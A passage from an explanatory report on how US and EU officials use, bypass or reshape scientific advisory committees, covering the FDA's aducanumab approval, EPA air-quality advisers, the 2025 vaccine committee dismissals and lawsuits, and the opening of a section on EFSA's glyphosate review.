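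The FDA continued to consider the drug for ordinary approval until April 2021, when an internal council also gave unfavourable feedback. Within three weeks, officials told Biogen they would consider accelerated approval instead. That procedure allows a sponsor to rely on a surrogate, a measurement reasonably likely to predict a benefit to patients, but requires the sponsor to confirm the benefit in a later trial. The surrogate here was the reduction in plaque. The FDA approved the drug on 7 June 2021 and gave Biogen until August 2029 to complete the confirmatory trial.

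Billy Dunn, who ran the FDA's neuroscience office and had led its side of the joint work, wrote to the committee's chairman that day. In *Accelerated Approval of Aducanumab NDA for Alzheimer's disease*, Dunn (2021) reported the vote accurately and explained why the agency had approved the drug anyway. He also acknowledged that the committee had not directly discussed accelerated approval at the meeting. The members came closest with the third question, which was whether the drug changed the biology of the disease, not whether that change was likely to help patients. Only five of the 11 members voted yes.

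The FDA published the committee's finding and gave its reasons for overriding it. But it approved the drug on grounds it had never put to the committee, though it could have called the members back to ask. Three members resigned within weeks. One of them, Aaron Kesselheim, also a co-author of Daval's, called the approval "probably the worst drug approval decision in recent U.S. history".

An internal FDA review, finished a week before the approval, concluded that the agency's close work with Biogen was appropriate because patients badly needed a treatment, but that the joint document was not, because FDA staff disagreed among themselves. The review found that the document did not give the statisticians' view equal weight. The House committees' staff went further, arguing that the FDA had committed to the collaboration before it knew whether the data justified one. They recommended that the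 agency record all substantive contacts with sponsors and adopt rules for joint documents. The FDA and Biogen both defended themselves in statements, according to Fortune's *Alzheimer’s drug approval by FDA ‘rife with irregularities,’ Congress finds* (2022).

### From approval to withdrawal

The advisers' verdict and the statistician's dissent had been public since the meeting, seven months before the FDA approved the drug. Doctors and insurers therefore already knew that 10 of the 11 advisers had rejected the main evidence and that the eleventh was unsure. Several large medical centres, insurers and the Department of Veterans Affairs declined to offer or cover the drug. In April 2022 Medicare limited coverage to patients in approved studies.

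Biogen had priced the drug at $56,000 a year and estimated that annual revenue could peak at $18 billion. Revenue in 2021 was $3 million. Biogen roughly halved the price, dismantled most of its sales operation in 2022, and announced in January 2024 that it would stop selling the drug and end the confirmatory trial.

The vote probably helped those who refused to pay, because they could point to the FDA's own advisers. But nobody can separate its effect from the effects of the public trial results, the very high price, and doctors' knowledge of the drug's safety risks. If the drug had been cheap, or if Medicare had deferred to the FDA as it usually does, the same vote might have changed very little.

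The vote also didn't expose how officials had prepared the meeting. The members could tell that the briefing document was slanted, but they couldn't see the unrecorded calls or the statisticians' exclusion from the working group. A news site, a consumer group's complaints and a congressional investigation revealed those, mostly after the drug was on sale. Public meetings reveal less if officials and a company have already agreed on the presentation in private.

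Later trials have not settled whether the FDA was right about plaque. In September 2022 Biogen and its partner Eisai announced that lecanemab, a similar antibody, had slowed cognitive decline in a trial of almost 1,800 people. Two months later Roche's gantenerumab, which also targets amyloid, failed in two trials. Lecanemab's success somewhat supports the FDA's reasoning, but it doesn't show that aducanumab worked, and Biogen ended the trial that might have shown this.

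### Fewer meetings and published rejections

In September 2025, George Tidmarsh, then head of the FDA's drug centre, said the agency "would like to get away" from committee meetings on individual drugs. KFF Health News' *Under Trump, FDA Seeks To Abandon Expert Reviews of New Drugs* reported that the agency had held only seven advisory committee meetings since President Trump's return to office, compared with 22 in the same period a year earlier. Tidmarsh thought the meetings took too much work, and wanted committees to discuss general questions instead, such as how to measure whether drugs for a particular disease are effective.

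Robert Califf, President Biden's FDA commissioner, had also supported more general meetings, according to Pink Sheet's *US FDA Advisory Committees' Future*. But he told KFF Health News that Tidmarsh's reasoning was hard to follow, because FDA staff benefit from hearing other experts before making up their minds. In 2022, before he ran the agency, Makary had also taken a different view, calling the FDA's failure to consult its vaccine advisers about a booster "a slap in the face to science".

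Tidmarsh argued that the meetings were redundant because the FDA had begun publishing its complete response letters, which tell a company why the agency has declined to approve its product. The agency released 89 letters in September 2025 and promised to release new ones as it sent them. Outsiders had previously needed a freedom of information request to get one. Critics of the retreat from committees praised this gain in transparency. A company that misrepresents a rejection to investors now risks being contradicted by the published letter.

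The letters are a poor substitute for a committee. They appear after the decision and present only the agency's view. The agency also writes them only when it declines to approve a drug, so there would have been none for aducanumab, which it approved. Peter Lurie, a former FDA official, also distinguished telling the public why an application failed from asking outsiders for advice before deciding.

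The FDA has not abandoned votes on individual drugs. Fattorini (2025) noted in *The FDA's emerging aversion to advisory committees* that Tidmarsh later walked back his remarks. A committee met in July 2026 to vote on treatments for Duchenne muscular dystrophy and melanoma, according to RAPS's *This Week at FDA*. On 30 September, the FDA (2026) announced a national search for new members and called the committees a "cornerstone" of its process.

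Another vote that July showed how much a panel's membership matters. *FDA panel endorses broader use of certain peptides* (Fidler, 2026) reports that members narrowly backed wider use of four peptides (short chains of amino acids) despite a lack of substantive evidence that they were safe or effective. The result was a victory for Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, who had dismissed the government's vaccine advisers the year before. A different July issue of RAPS's *This Week at FDA* reported that FDA staff had raised concerns internally about conflicts of interest before the meeting. Under Makary, the agency had also convened panels outside the committee system. A watchdog who attended one, on hormone replacement therapy, said that Makary had filled it with people who shared his views and that the public had no chance to comment.

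Makary has since left, and the FDA has had a series of acting heads. Gardner (2026) reported on 1 December 2026, in *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as ‘acting’ commissioner*, that some analysts expected the agency to have no full-time chief for the rest of Trump's term. Because the FDA decides when to consult a committee on a drug, each new head can revive the votes or let them lapse without asking Congress.

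## Air pollution advisers at the US Environmental Protection Agency

The FDA can avoid unwelcome advice on a drug by not asking for it. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) can't do that in its regular reviews of national air quality standards, because Congress requires the Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee to take part. But the EPA's administrator, a political appointee, chooses the committee's members. Since 2017, officials serving presidents of both parties have used that power to change who advises the agency.

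### What the committee does

Congress created the committee in 1977. Its seven members must include a physician, a member of the National Academy of Sciences and someone from a state air pollution agency, according to the federal court ruling *Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc. v. U.S. Environmental Protection Agency* (Cote, 2020). The law doesn't specify who fills the other four seats. The committee has usually relied on larger panels of specialists for the detailed work on each pollutant.

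A national standard limits how much of a pollutant the outdoor air may contain. States with areas over the limit must plan how to clean them up, and companies there face stricter permit requirements for new plants. The D.C. Circuit appeals court's ruling in *Commonwealth of Kentucky v. EPA* (2026) describes how the EPA sets a standard. Agency staff first compile the research. Every five years the committee reviews the science and the existing standard, and recommends any changes about a year before the administrator's deadline. The administrator then chooses a limit that protects public health with "an adequate margin of safety", and may not consider the cost. If the choice differs in any important respect from the committee's recommendations, the administrator must publish the reasons.

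Judges take the committee's advice seriously, so an administrator has a much easier case to defend when his advisers agree with him. That makes the seats worth fighting over. In Mondaq's *EPA Again Reconstitutes the SAB and CASAC*, a lawyer who follows the committee calls its agreement both necessary and sufficient for a standard to survive in court. "Necessary" is slightly too strong, since in 2013 the D.C. Circuit upheld an ozone limit weaker than the committee had recommended.

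### The grant directive

On 31 October 2017 Scott Pruitt, President Trump's first EPA administrator, barred anyone who held an EPA research grant from the agency's 22 advisory committees. The ban exempted grants to state, tribal and local governments. Pruitt wanted advisers to be free from any real or apparent interference with their objectivity, according to the EPA's *Administrator Pruitt Issues Directive to Ensure Independence, Geographic Diversity & Integrity* (2017). The agency calculated that members of three major panels had received about $77 million in grants over three years while serving, according to The Daily Signal's *EPA Chief Scott Pruitt Bars Government-Funded Science Advisers From Panels*.

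Until then, grant holders could serve if they disclosed their finances. They had to withdraw when a committee discussed their own research, and the public minutes recorded their withdrawal. Under the new rule, the EPA told Peter Adams, a chemical engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, to give up either his grant or his place on the specialist panel for fine particles. He kept the grant, and the agency removed him in 2018.

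Pruitt also appointed Tony Cox, a Denver consultant, to chair the main committee. According to SEJ's *Air Pollution*, a senior executive of the US Chamber of Commerce, which regularly opposes stricter environmental rules, had nominated him. When the committee reviewed the evidence on fine particles in 2019, only one of its seven members came from a university. Most of the others worked for government agencies, mainly state and local ones. So the academics had lost seats mostly to the kind of officials the directive exempted, rather than to company employees.

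### Two panels and one body of evidence

Fine particles, or soot, come from sources such as coal-fired power plants and vehicle exhausts, and researchers have linked them to heart and lung disease and early death. In October 2018 Andrew Wheeler, Pruitt's successor, disbanded the specialist panel that was to help review the limit on fine particles. The following spring the main committee told the EPA that it lacked the expertise to do the review alone and asked for the panel back, or one like it, but Wheeler gave the committee a pool of consultants instead.

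The former panel members met anyway in October 2019, hosted by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group. They recommended cutting the annual limit from 12 micrograms per cubic metre to between 8 and 10. The official committee could not agree on whether to lower the limit. Members who wanted to keep it thought the link between particles and deaths was still too uncertain. Those who wanted to lower it pointed to recent studies that found harm in places where the air already met the standard.

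Wheeler kept the limit at 12 in December 2020, reasoning that the average pollution level across the main studies, 13.5, was above it.

The two groups read largely the same research in the same year, so the difference between them probably had a lot to do with their membership. The unofficial panel had the specialists whose help the official committee had asked for, although it was not a neutral point of comparison, since the EPA had dismissed its members and an advocacy group had organised their meeting.

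The duty to give reasons did very little to constrain Wheeler. He had to explain his decision, but a divided committee had given him no agreed recommendation to depart from, and he could adopt the arguments of the members who shared his view. An administrator can create this situation with a few well-chosen appointments, without winning over a majority of scientists.

### Why the courts rejected the directive

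Two trial courts had ruled that they had no power to review Pruitt's directive. Judge Denise Cote disagreed, and in February 2020 she found the grant ban "arbitrary and capricious", the legal term for an agency decision that is not adequately reasoned.

Cote did not require the EPA to let grant holders serve, but an agency that changes its policy has to explain why the old one no longer works. The EPA's own handbook stated that there should generally be no question about the independence of scientists who had won grants in a peer-reviewed competition. The EPA explained its change of position in half a page and could not produce an example of biased advice from a grant holder. It also had not worked out how many members held grants, or whether removing them would upset the balance of views that the Federal Advisory Committee Act requires.

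In April a unanimous panel of the D.C. Circuit reached a similar conclusion in a separate case. Two of the judges were appointed by President Clinton and one by President Reagan, according to E&E News' *D.C. Circuit hands down ‘resounding win for science’*. The court also found that the EPA had wrongly bypassed the Office of Government Ethics, which must approve an agency's additions to federal ethics rules. But it rejected the claim that the ban was unlawful merely because it was stricter than those rules, according to Justia's *Physicians for Social Responsibility v. Wheeler* (2020). A ban with better evidence and the ethics office's approval might therefore have survived.

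Cote struck down the ban that same month. Her order stopped the EPA from using the ban in future but did not make the agency reconsider any committee's membership, according to National Law Review's *Three Strikes and the EPA’s Scientist Advisory Committees Directive May Be Out*. The committee had already given its divided advice on particles, which Wheeler relied on eight months after the ruling.

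### Is a research grant a conflict of interest?

Pruitt's supporters had a serious argument. The committee checks the EPA's work, and a scientist who hopes for another EPA grant has a reason not to offend the agency. If a drug manufacturer funded an adviser's laboratory, people would not be reassured to hear that the laboratory had won the money in a fair competition. Those who did not mind the $77 million from the EPA would probably have objected to the same sum from oil companies.

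But unlike a drug company, which always wants its drug approved, the EPA has preferences that change with its leadership. Critics suspected grant holders of a pro-regulatory bias, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Rejects Trump Reforms of EPA Science Advisory Committees*. If grants made scientists eager to please the agency, though, grant holders serving under Pruitt should have leaned towards weaker rules. The committee's earlier record doesn't suggest much deference either. In 2008, when most members came from universities and private research institutes, it was attacking several of the agency's decisions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Air Quality Standards and Sound Science*.

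A stronger version of the argument is that scientists who study the harm from a pollutant may get more funding, from any source, if people believe it is dangerous. But Pruitt's rule would not have removed that bias, because it covered only current grants from one agency.

The exemption for governments is also hard to defend. If EPA money makes a professor less independent, it should do the same to a state official whose agency receives it. And the directive did nothing about money from industry. Federal ethics rules stop advisers from working on a "particular matter" that affects their finances, but that term excludes broad policies affecting a large and diverse group. A national air standard is probably such a policy, so someone paid by a polluting company could help review it.

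Grants are an interest that justifies disclosure and withdrawal from some discussions, and might even justify a limit on how many grant holders serve at once. They don't justify disqualifying people for one kind of money while ignoring another. A ban is also likely to exclude leaders in their fields, because EPA grants are very competitive, a point made in the briefs described in the Emmett Clinic's *Courts Strike Down EPA Advisory Committee Directive* (2020).

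Asking candidates how they would vote on the soot limit would cause a scandal, but a rule like this can influence a committee's conclusions without mentioning anyone's opinions. Financial ties go with particular employers, and people with different employers tend to see the evidence differently. University researchers who study the harm from air pollution often hold EPA grants, while industry consultants rarely do. Excluding grant holders therefore shifts the committee towards the consultants, and excluding only people with industry money would shift it back. This would happen even if Pruitt sincerely cared about independence. Outsiders can judge such a rule without knowing the official's motives, by checking whether it treats similar interests alike and whether anyone has shown that the excluded people gave biased advice. Pruitt's rule excluded people with EPA grants but not those with industry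 money, and no one had shown that the grant holders' advice was biased.

### Dismissals under two presidents

In March 2021 Michael Regan, President Biden's EPA administrator, dismissed all seven members of the clean air committee and 47 members of the Science Advisory Board, which advises the agency more broadly. He presented this as a way to restore scientific integrity after the grant ban and the loss of the specialist panels. Both grievances were real, but Cote had already removed the ban, so Regan could have appointed grant holders as seats became vacant. The mass dismissal was faster, but it also removed advisers who had done nothing wrong.

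Stanley Young, a statistician dismissed from the Science Advisory Board, sued that October, and Cox joined him. They said that Regan had purged the committees because their members stood in the way of his policies, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Young v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (2022). Young's complaint also accused Regan of packing the new committees with academics who held multi-million-dollar EPA grants. In July 2024 the D.C. Circuit ordered the claims dismissed because neither man had standing, the legal right to bring them (Climate Case Chart, *Young v. EPA*), so it never decided whether an administrator may dismiss a whole committee. By default, whoever appoints federal advisers can dismiss them at will.

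Regan's committee agreed unanimously that the soot limit of 12 was too high. A majority recommended 8 to 10, and a minority 10 to 11. The unofficial panel had also recommended 8 to 10 in 2019, but the two groups weren't fully independent, because the EPA had brought back several of that panel's scientists. The change of members doesn't fully explain the new recommendations, though. New studies had come out since the previous review, and one of the two members who served in both reviews had supported 12 the first time and changed position. Regan set the limit at 9 in early 2024.

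The next dismissal came eight days after President Trump returned to office in January 2025, when James Payne, the acting administrator, removed the members of both bodies by email. He wrote that the agency was updating the committees to get "scientific advice consistent with its legal obligations to advance our core mission", according to Michigan Public (2025). This reason was even vaguer than the one for Pruitt's directive, and it identified no problem with the advice or the advisers.

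### The committee and the soot limit in 2026

The clean air committee had no members for more than 13 months. The statute required a full review of the standards by the end of 2025, which fell in the middle of that gap.

Lee Zeldin, Trump's new administrator, filled the seats in March 2026. The EPA's *Administrator Zeldin Announces Selection of Members* (2026) lists Cox, again as chairman, and Young, both of whom had sued over the 2021 changes. Two other members work for state regulators, a third works for the steelmaker Nucor, and a fourth works for Orion Engineered Carbons. The physician's seat went to Brian Joondeph, an ophthalmologist. Joselow (2026) reported that it had previously gone to lung and heart specialists and others who had studied the effects of air pollution. None of the seven members is an academic researcher, although many academics had been nominated, according to *Zeldin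 skips over academics for influential EPA advisory panel* (Reilly and Guillén, 2026).

Zeldin promised "rigorous, independent" advice and said he wanted state regulators to have a stronger voice. Company staff also know things that professors may not, such as how a factory could cut its emissions. That knowledge helps with the committee's secondary task of advising on the effects of different ways to meet a standard. It is much less relevant to the standard itself, because the law forbids the administrator to consider cost or feasibility when setting it. Zeldin did choose academics for another panel, the Science Advisory Board, where 21 of the 37 people he named in April came from universities, according to Bloomberg Tax's *EPA Chief Zeldin Names New Members of Science Advisory Board* (2026).

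Meanwhile, in November 2025, his agency asked the D.C. Circuit to strike down the agency's own soot limit, agreeing with industry groups that Regan had exceeded his authority and should have considered costs. The D.C. Circuit (2026) refused on 26 June, finding that Regan had adequately explained why he departed from the 2020 decision, citing the new studies and the committee's unanimous view that 12 was too high. Some states had accused him of using the limit to pursue climate policy, but the judges noted that he had followed the committee's recommendation and that the states had not accused its members of improper motives.

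The duty to give reasons had much more effect here than in 2020. The administration could dismiss the advisers, but their advice was already part of the record that Regan had used to justify the limit, and the court judged the limit on that record. However, the science was only part of the case. The EPA's own objections concerned legal authority and cost, and earlier rulings had largely settled the cost question.

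The limit is still in force, but the EPA has been slow to apply it. In July a federal judge ruled that the agency had missed its deadline for identifying areas with too much soot (SEJ, *EPA Violated Key Soot Standard in Clean Air Act, Court Rules*, 2026). It now has until 6 February 2027 (Jones, *EPA Air Standards and Public Health Risks*, 2026). In August the US Chamber of Commerce and other industry groups asked the Supreme Court to take up the case against the limit (Chemnick, *Industry asks Supreme Court to scuttle Biden soot standards*, 2026).

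Some of the dismissed advisers have also begun to regroup under two non-profits (Borst, 2026, *Dismissed EPA science advisers reconvene under nonprofits*). They can publish their own reading of the evidence, as the particle panel did in 2019, but the administrator only has to explain departures from the advice of the committee Zeldin appointed. If that committee recommends going back to 12, he would still have to explain why the studies behind the lower limit no longer persuade him. But he would have his official advisers' support, and the D.C. Circuit gives an agency's scientific judgements "an extreme degree of deference".

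## The US vaccine advisory committee dismissed in 2025

The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices recommends how Americans should use vaccines, and several federal statutes oblige insurers and public programmes to pay for what it recommends. Its votes therefore have more legal force than the advice of the clean air committee, which an EPA administrator can reject by explaining why. In June 2025 Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, dismissed all 17 members of the vaccine committee. By the autumn of 2026 a court had suspended most of their replacements, the committee could not meet, and doctors' organisations were publishing their own vaccine schedules.

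### What a vote obliges others to do

The committee dates from 1964 and advises the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). If the CDC's director adopts one of its recommendations, the agency adds it to the immunization schedules that doctors follow. Judge Brian Murphy set out the legal consequences when he ruled on the dismissals (Murphy, 2026, *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Injunction*):

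- Private insurers must cover recommended vaccines at no cost to the patient.
- Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, must provide them to many of its members, and veterans' health benefits follow the committee's adult schedule.
- The Vaccines for Children programme, through which the government buys vaccines for children in low-income families, must follow a list that the committee sets in a separate vote.
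- A federal no-fault scheme compensates people injured by a vaccine only if the CDC recommends that type of vaccine for routine use in children or pregnant women. Doctors who depart from the schedule may therefore be easier to sue.

Many states also refer to the committee in their own laws, including rules on which vaccines a child needs to attend school. The government argued in court that states were free to ignore the schedule. Murphy thought this unrealistic because some states would risk losing federal money.

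### How the committee used to work

Work groups did most of the preparation, studying the research on a vaccine and drafting a recommendation with help from about 30 liaison organisations, many of them medical societies. The full committee then reviewed the evidence at a public meeting and voted. IDSA Reporter's *ACIP disruption leaves vaccine policy questions unresolved* (2026) describes the published framework members used to turn evidence into a decision. They had to weigh a vaccine's benefits and harms and consider how serious the disease was as a public health problem, what patients valued, whether people would accept the vaccine, what it would cost, whether it would be fair, and whether clinics could deliver it.

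The committee's review of the HPV vaccine, which prevents several cancers, shows what the framework added. Members considered extending the vaccine to adults aged 27 to 45, but found that the benefit varied greatly from person to person and that a routine recommendation would be expensive. They chose a weaker category called shared clinical decision-making, in which there is no default and doctor and patient decide case by case. Under a routine recommendation, the doctor gives the vaccine unless there is a reason not to. Before 2025 the CDC had put only four vaccines in the weaker category, including HPV, each time for particular age groups and after using the framework.

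Choosing a new member took about two years. The CDC searched widely for candidates, and applicants submitted letters of recommendation and forms about their financial interests. A steering committee then reviewed the applicants in depth.

### The dismissals of June 2025

Kennedy removed the committee's 17 members on 9 June 2025. He said conflicts of interest had plagued the committee and it had become a "rubber stamp" for vaccines (Robinson, 2026, *Judge Blocks Appointees to RFK Jr.’s Vaccine Panel*). His department presented the move as a way to restore public trust.

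Genevieve Kanter, whose research on the FDA's drug advisers found that some financial ties were associated with favourable votes, examined the vaccine committee's disclosures with colleagues in 2025. They found that the share of members reporting a conflict of interest had fallen from about 43% in 2000 to about 5% in 2024. These figures depend on members reporting their interests honestly, and they don't measure a general sympathy for vaccines among people who have spent their careers on them. But they are hard to reconcile with the claim that conflicts in 2025 were bad enough to disqualify every member. Kennedy could have removed the few members with significant conflicts, or tightened the rules for the next appointments.

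Instead he announced the first replacements two days later. His staff had less than four months to find candidates, even if they started on the day he took office that February. They skipped the usual public notice and the committee's online application process. Someone mainly worried about conflicts of interest would probably screen the new members more carefully than the old ones.

Kennedy made more appointments in September 2025 and in January and February 2026. He also removed representatives of the liaison organisations from the work groups, calling them "special interest groups". Medical societies do have interests, since their members earn money from giving vaccines, but they had also supplied much of the expertise for reviewing the evidence. The committee lost that expertise when most of its own members were new to the subject.

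### What the new committee decided, and what others decided without it

The committee voted at three meetings in 2025. The table covers the changes at issue in the later lawsuit. *What You Need to Know About Changes to Childhood Vaccines* (Lee, 2025) reports that at the September meeting the committee also recommended against giving children under four a combined vaccine for measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox, and postponed a vote on hepatitis B.

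| Date | Change | Committee's role | After the March 2026 ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Kennedy told the CDC to stop recommending COVID vaccines for healthy children and pregnant women | Not consulted | Not suspended |
| June 2025 | No flu vaccines containing thimerosal, a mercury-based preservative | Voted for it | Suspended |
| September 2025 | COVID vaccines moved from routine to shared decision-making | Voted for it | Suspended |
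| December 2025 | Hepatitis B vaccination, including the dose at birth, left to individual decision if the mother tests negative | Voted for it, 8 to 3 | Suspended |
| January 2026 | Routine childhood vaccinations cut from 17 to 11 | Not involved | Suspended |

The December vote ended the recommendation that every newborn receive the hepatitis B vaccine, which Say Ahhh! Health Policy Blog's *Court order presses pause on new ACIP committee* (2026) called long-standing. A mother can pass the virus to her baby at birth, and infection that early often becomes chronic. One argument for treating babies differently if their mothers test negative is that their immediate risk is low. The argument for vaccinating all newborns is that hospitals miss some infected mothers and that babies can also catch the virus from other people. The plaintiffs alleged that members and invited speakers made inaccurate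 or misleading claims before each of the contested votes, but Murphy did not rule on that allegation.

Moving a vaccine to shared decision-making does not generally end insurance coverage, so these votes had less immediate effect than the committee's legal power allowed. They removed the presumption that a child would get the vaccine and gave doctors extra, unpaid counselling work.

The January change was the largest, and the new committee had no part in it. In December, President Trump had ordered the health department to bring the American schedule closer to those of other developed countries. Jim O'Neill, then the CDC's acting director, made the cuts on the advice of the heads of three other agencies, after discussions with officials from Japan, Germany and Denmark. The government argued that a shorter schedule would restore trust in vaccines generally and so increase uptake of those that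 remained. Murphy noted that this argument did not address evidence about the danger of lower vaccination rates against the diseases the government had downgraded.

Oddly, the administration bypassed a committee it had just filled with its own choices. It may have wanted speed, since the president had asked for a fast-track review. The decision suggests that even hand-picked advisers can be inconvenient to an official who wants to act quickly.

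### Whether the committee was "fairly balanced"

The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups sued in July 2025 over the COVID directive, and later expanded the suit to cover the new appointments and the other changes. On 16 March 2026 Murphy granted much of what they asked for. His ruling was preliminary, so he decided only that they were likely to win.

The Federal Advisory Committee Act's requirement of fair balance is vague, and courts usually leave such judgements to the agency. Murphy interpreted it using the committee's own charter, which requires members to know about immunization and public health or to have expertise in using, researching or assessing vaccines. He found that at most six of the 15 members had meaningful experience with vaccines. That count includes two members he assumed were qualified, without checking, because they had joined so recently. Of the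 other 13, six appeared to have no relevant expertise and three too little. One of those three, a professor of operations management, had published two papers on vaccines, both in the months around his appointment.

Murphy acknowledged that many of these people were experts in other fields, and that better evidence might show more relevant experience. The government had offered little beyond the short biographies on the committee's website. It also had not explained why it abandoned its usual selection process. As with the EPA's ban on grant holders, the lack of an explanation was much of what hurt the government's case in court.

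His approach depends on documents that officials can change. He relied on one such document, a membership balance plan, which describes the expertise a committee needs and how the agency will find it. When Kennedy began making appointments, federal regulations required every advisory committee to have one. That requirement ended in December 2025, so a future court might have much less to measure a new committee against.

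Murphy suspended the 13 appointments, every vote those members had taken, and the January schedule. He left the May 2025 directive alone because it may have become moot once the CDC changed its schedules. He also refused to bar the committee from meeting or to choose which members should stay, leaving Kennedy free to appoint a lawful committee. He did not reinstate the 17 dismissed members.

Critics saw this as judicial overreach. A government lawyer objected to courts supervising vaccine policy, as Robinson reported, and the law professor Jonathan Turley criticised the judge in *Murphy’s Law* (Turley, 2026). But the government weakened its case by claiming almost unlimited discretion. When Murphy asked whether a court could review a hypothetical CDC policy of sponsoring lunches where people could catch measles, the government's lawyer said no.

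### A committee that cannot meet

The administration appealed only the suspension of the 13 members, not the suspension of their votes or of the January schedule, so the older recommendations remain in force while the case continues. The government's *Motion to Expedite Appeal and for Expedited Briefing Schedule* (Woodward and Zorn, 2026) complained that one judge had "frozen the architecture of the national immunization system".

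The appeals court heard the case on 6 October 2026. *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy's vaccine panel appointments* (Raymond, 2026) reports the government's argument that Kennedy could not rebuild the committee because Murphy might block his next choices too. That is a weak excuse for seven months without a quorum. Murphy had expressly left new appointments to the department, which could have reduced the risk of another block by choosing vaccine specialists through the usual process. The government's objection to the remedy may be stronger. Chief Judge David Barron said that Murphy had not explained what authorised him to block the appointees, and that it was hard to know what harm the block was meant to address.

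The court does not appear to have ruled yet. The committee had not met since the March ruling and had cancelled two meetings by the day of the hearing. Stobbe (2026) reported in *CDC vaccine policy recommendations grind to a halt under Health Secretary Kennedy* that decision-making had stopped. Rochelle Walensky, a former CDC director, told a medical conference that autumn that this left several questions unanswered, according to IDSA Reporter. Nobody had decided whether to recommend an extra early dose of measles vaccine during the current outbreak, or whether people over 75 need another dose against RSV, a respiratory virus. Decisions about what Vaccines for Children should cover had also stalled.

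The lawsuit therefore stopped the new committee's decisions but could not restore the old committee's work. It was also so slow that the votes had been in effect for three to nine months before they were suspended, and during that time doctors had to follow or openly defy them.

According to Walensky, the administration's June 2026 charter for a future committee narrowed its role in recommending vaccines and put more emphasis on other ways to prevent disease. The health department is accepting nominations for new members until 31 December. In August Kennedy was also looking for members for the National Vaccine Advisory Committee, a separate body that had last met in 2024, according to Roll Call's *Kennedy looks for new members for revamped vaccine committee* (2026). That week Trump signed an executive order calling for doctors to spread childhood shots over separate visits.

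### The substitute advisers

Medical societies began giving their own vaccine advice before the court acted. The American Academy of Pediatrics published its own vaccine schedule in August 2025, and AAP (2026) has since described how it makes its recommendations. Several other societies did the same for their patients. The Cancer Letter's *Cancer vaccine policy in limbo as CDC keeps canceling advisory meetings* (2026) reported in October that such societies had been trying to fill the committee's role for more than a year.

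California, Oregon, Washington and Hawaii agreed in September 2025 to coordinate their vaccine guidance, and a group of northeastern states made a similar arrangement. The same month, AHIP, the main trade association for health insurers, said that until the end of 2026 its members would keep covering every vaccine the committee had recommended as of the start of September.

The substitutes have tried to copy the procedures that made the old committee credible. The Vaccine Integrity Project, an independent group, publishes its methods for finding and reviewing studies so that others can check its conclusions. Some doctors who used to depend on the CDC now trust it much less. Demetre Daskalakis, a former senior CDC official, advised clinicians to check other sources before believing information on the agency's website.

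But when people stopped trusting the committee, its legal powers did not pass to the bodies they trusted instead. The pediatricians' academy can persuade doctors to follow its schedule, but it can't oblige Medicaid to pay for a vaccine or add one to the federal programme that buys vaccines for children. On the day the academy published its schedule, Kennedy called it "corporate-friendly" and warned doctors that advice departing from the CDC's official list would not shield them from liability. Wealthier states and large insurers can voluntarily make up some of the shortfall. Families who rely on the federal programme are the most exposed, because no private group can replace what it buys.

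Even the people running the substitutes don't regard them as permanent. Jason Goldman, the immediate past president of the American College of Physicians, called the societies' work a "Band-Aid" and said they lacked the resources to replace a properly constituted committee. Having several sets of advice also creates the problem an official committee exists to solve, because a parent whose pediatrician and government disagree has to decide whom to trust.

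### Who should choose the members

The committee's legal powers gave Kennedy a strong reason to change its membership. An FDA official who dislikes a panel's vote can approve the drug anyway, and so gains little by replacing the panel. But Congress named the vaccine committee in the laws that decide who pays for vaccines. A health secretary who wants to change those obligations needs the committee to change its recommendations, and the surest way to get that is to choose its members. Murphy's ruling strengthens this incentive if it stands, because he held that the CDC cannot bypass the committee when it revises the vaccine schedule, as the administration tried to do in January.

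One case can't show how much the legal consequences mattered. Kennedy had campaigned against vaccines for years and might have replaced a purely advisory panel for its prestige alone. He is also refilling the National Vaccine Advisory Committee, whose advice has much less legal effect.

There is a democratic argument for letting Kennedy choose the committee's members. Requiring insurers and taxpayers to buy a vaccine involves judgements about cost and fairness, on which doctors have no special authority. Nobody elected the 17 dismissed members, whereas voters chose a president who had promised Kennedy a prominent role in health policy, and the Senate confirmed him. If experts select their own successors through a steering committee, a mistaken consensus could last for decades and no election could correct it.

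This is a good argument for letting an elected government make the final decision, but a weaker one for letting it choose what its advisers conclude. Under the committee's procedures, the CDC's director could reject a recommendation and document the decision. Voters would then know that officials had overruled the experts and could judge them for it. By replacing the experts, Kennedy could present his policy as expert advice, which makes it harder to hold him responsible.

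But the law makes open disagreement difficult. Murphy did not decide whether a director who had consulted the committee could then change the schedule against its advice. If the director cannot, Congress has made elected officials responsible for vaccine policy without giving them a direct way to overrule the committee, and every new secretary who disagrees with it will be tempted to replace its members.

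## Glyphosate and the European Food Safety Authority

The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) assesses the risks of food and pesticides for the European Union. The EU budget funds it, and it has had no purge like the one in which Robert F. Kennedy Jr. changed the American vaccine committee's advice by replacing its members. Critics distrust EFSA mainly because the companies that sell a product also supply most of the evidence about it. The longest dispute over this practice concerns glyphosate, the weedkiller in Monsanto's Roundup and one of the most widely used in the world.

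### How the EU approves a pesticide

Glyphosate is an active substance, the ingredient that kills the weeds. The products that farmers buy also contain co-formulants, other chemicals that help it work. The EU approves the active substance, and national authorities then decide which products containing it may go on sale. EFSA's *Glyphosate* describes who did what in the most recent renewal:

1. The applicants, a group of companies, submitted a dossier of safety studies and published research. Applicants commission and pay for the required studies themselves.
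2. Four member states drafted an assessment. In earlier reviews a single state did this.
3. The European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) decided how to classify the substance's hazards.
4. EFSA ran a peer review, in which its own staff and experts from national authorities commented on the draft, met to discuss disputed points and agreed on conclusions.
5. The European Commission made the decision, after national governments had voted on its proposal.

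If companies didn't pay for safety tests on their own products, taxpayers would have to, and officials might have to prove a chemical dangerous before they could keep it off the market. But the company also chooses the laboratory, and until 2021 it did not have to tell EFSA in advance which tests it had ordered. Inspectors can check a laboratory's records for fabricated data, but they are much less likely to notice that a company has withheld a sound study.

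### Two verdicts in 2015

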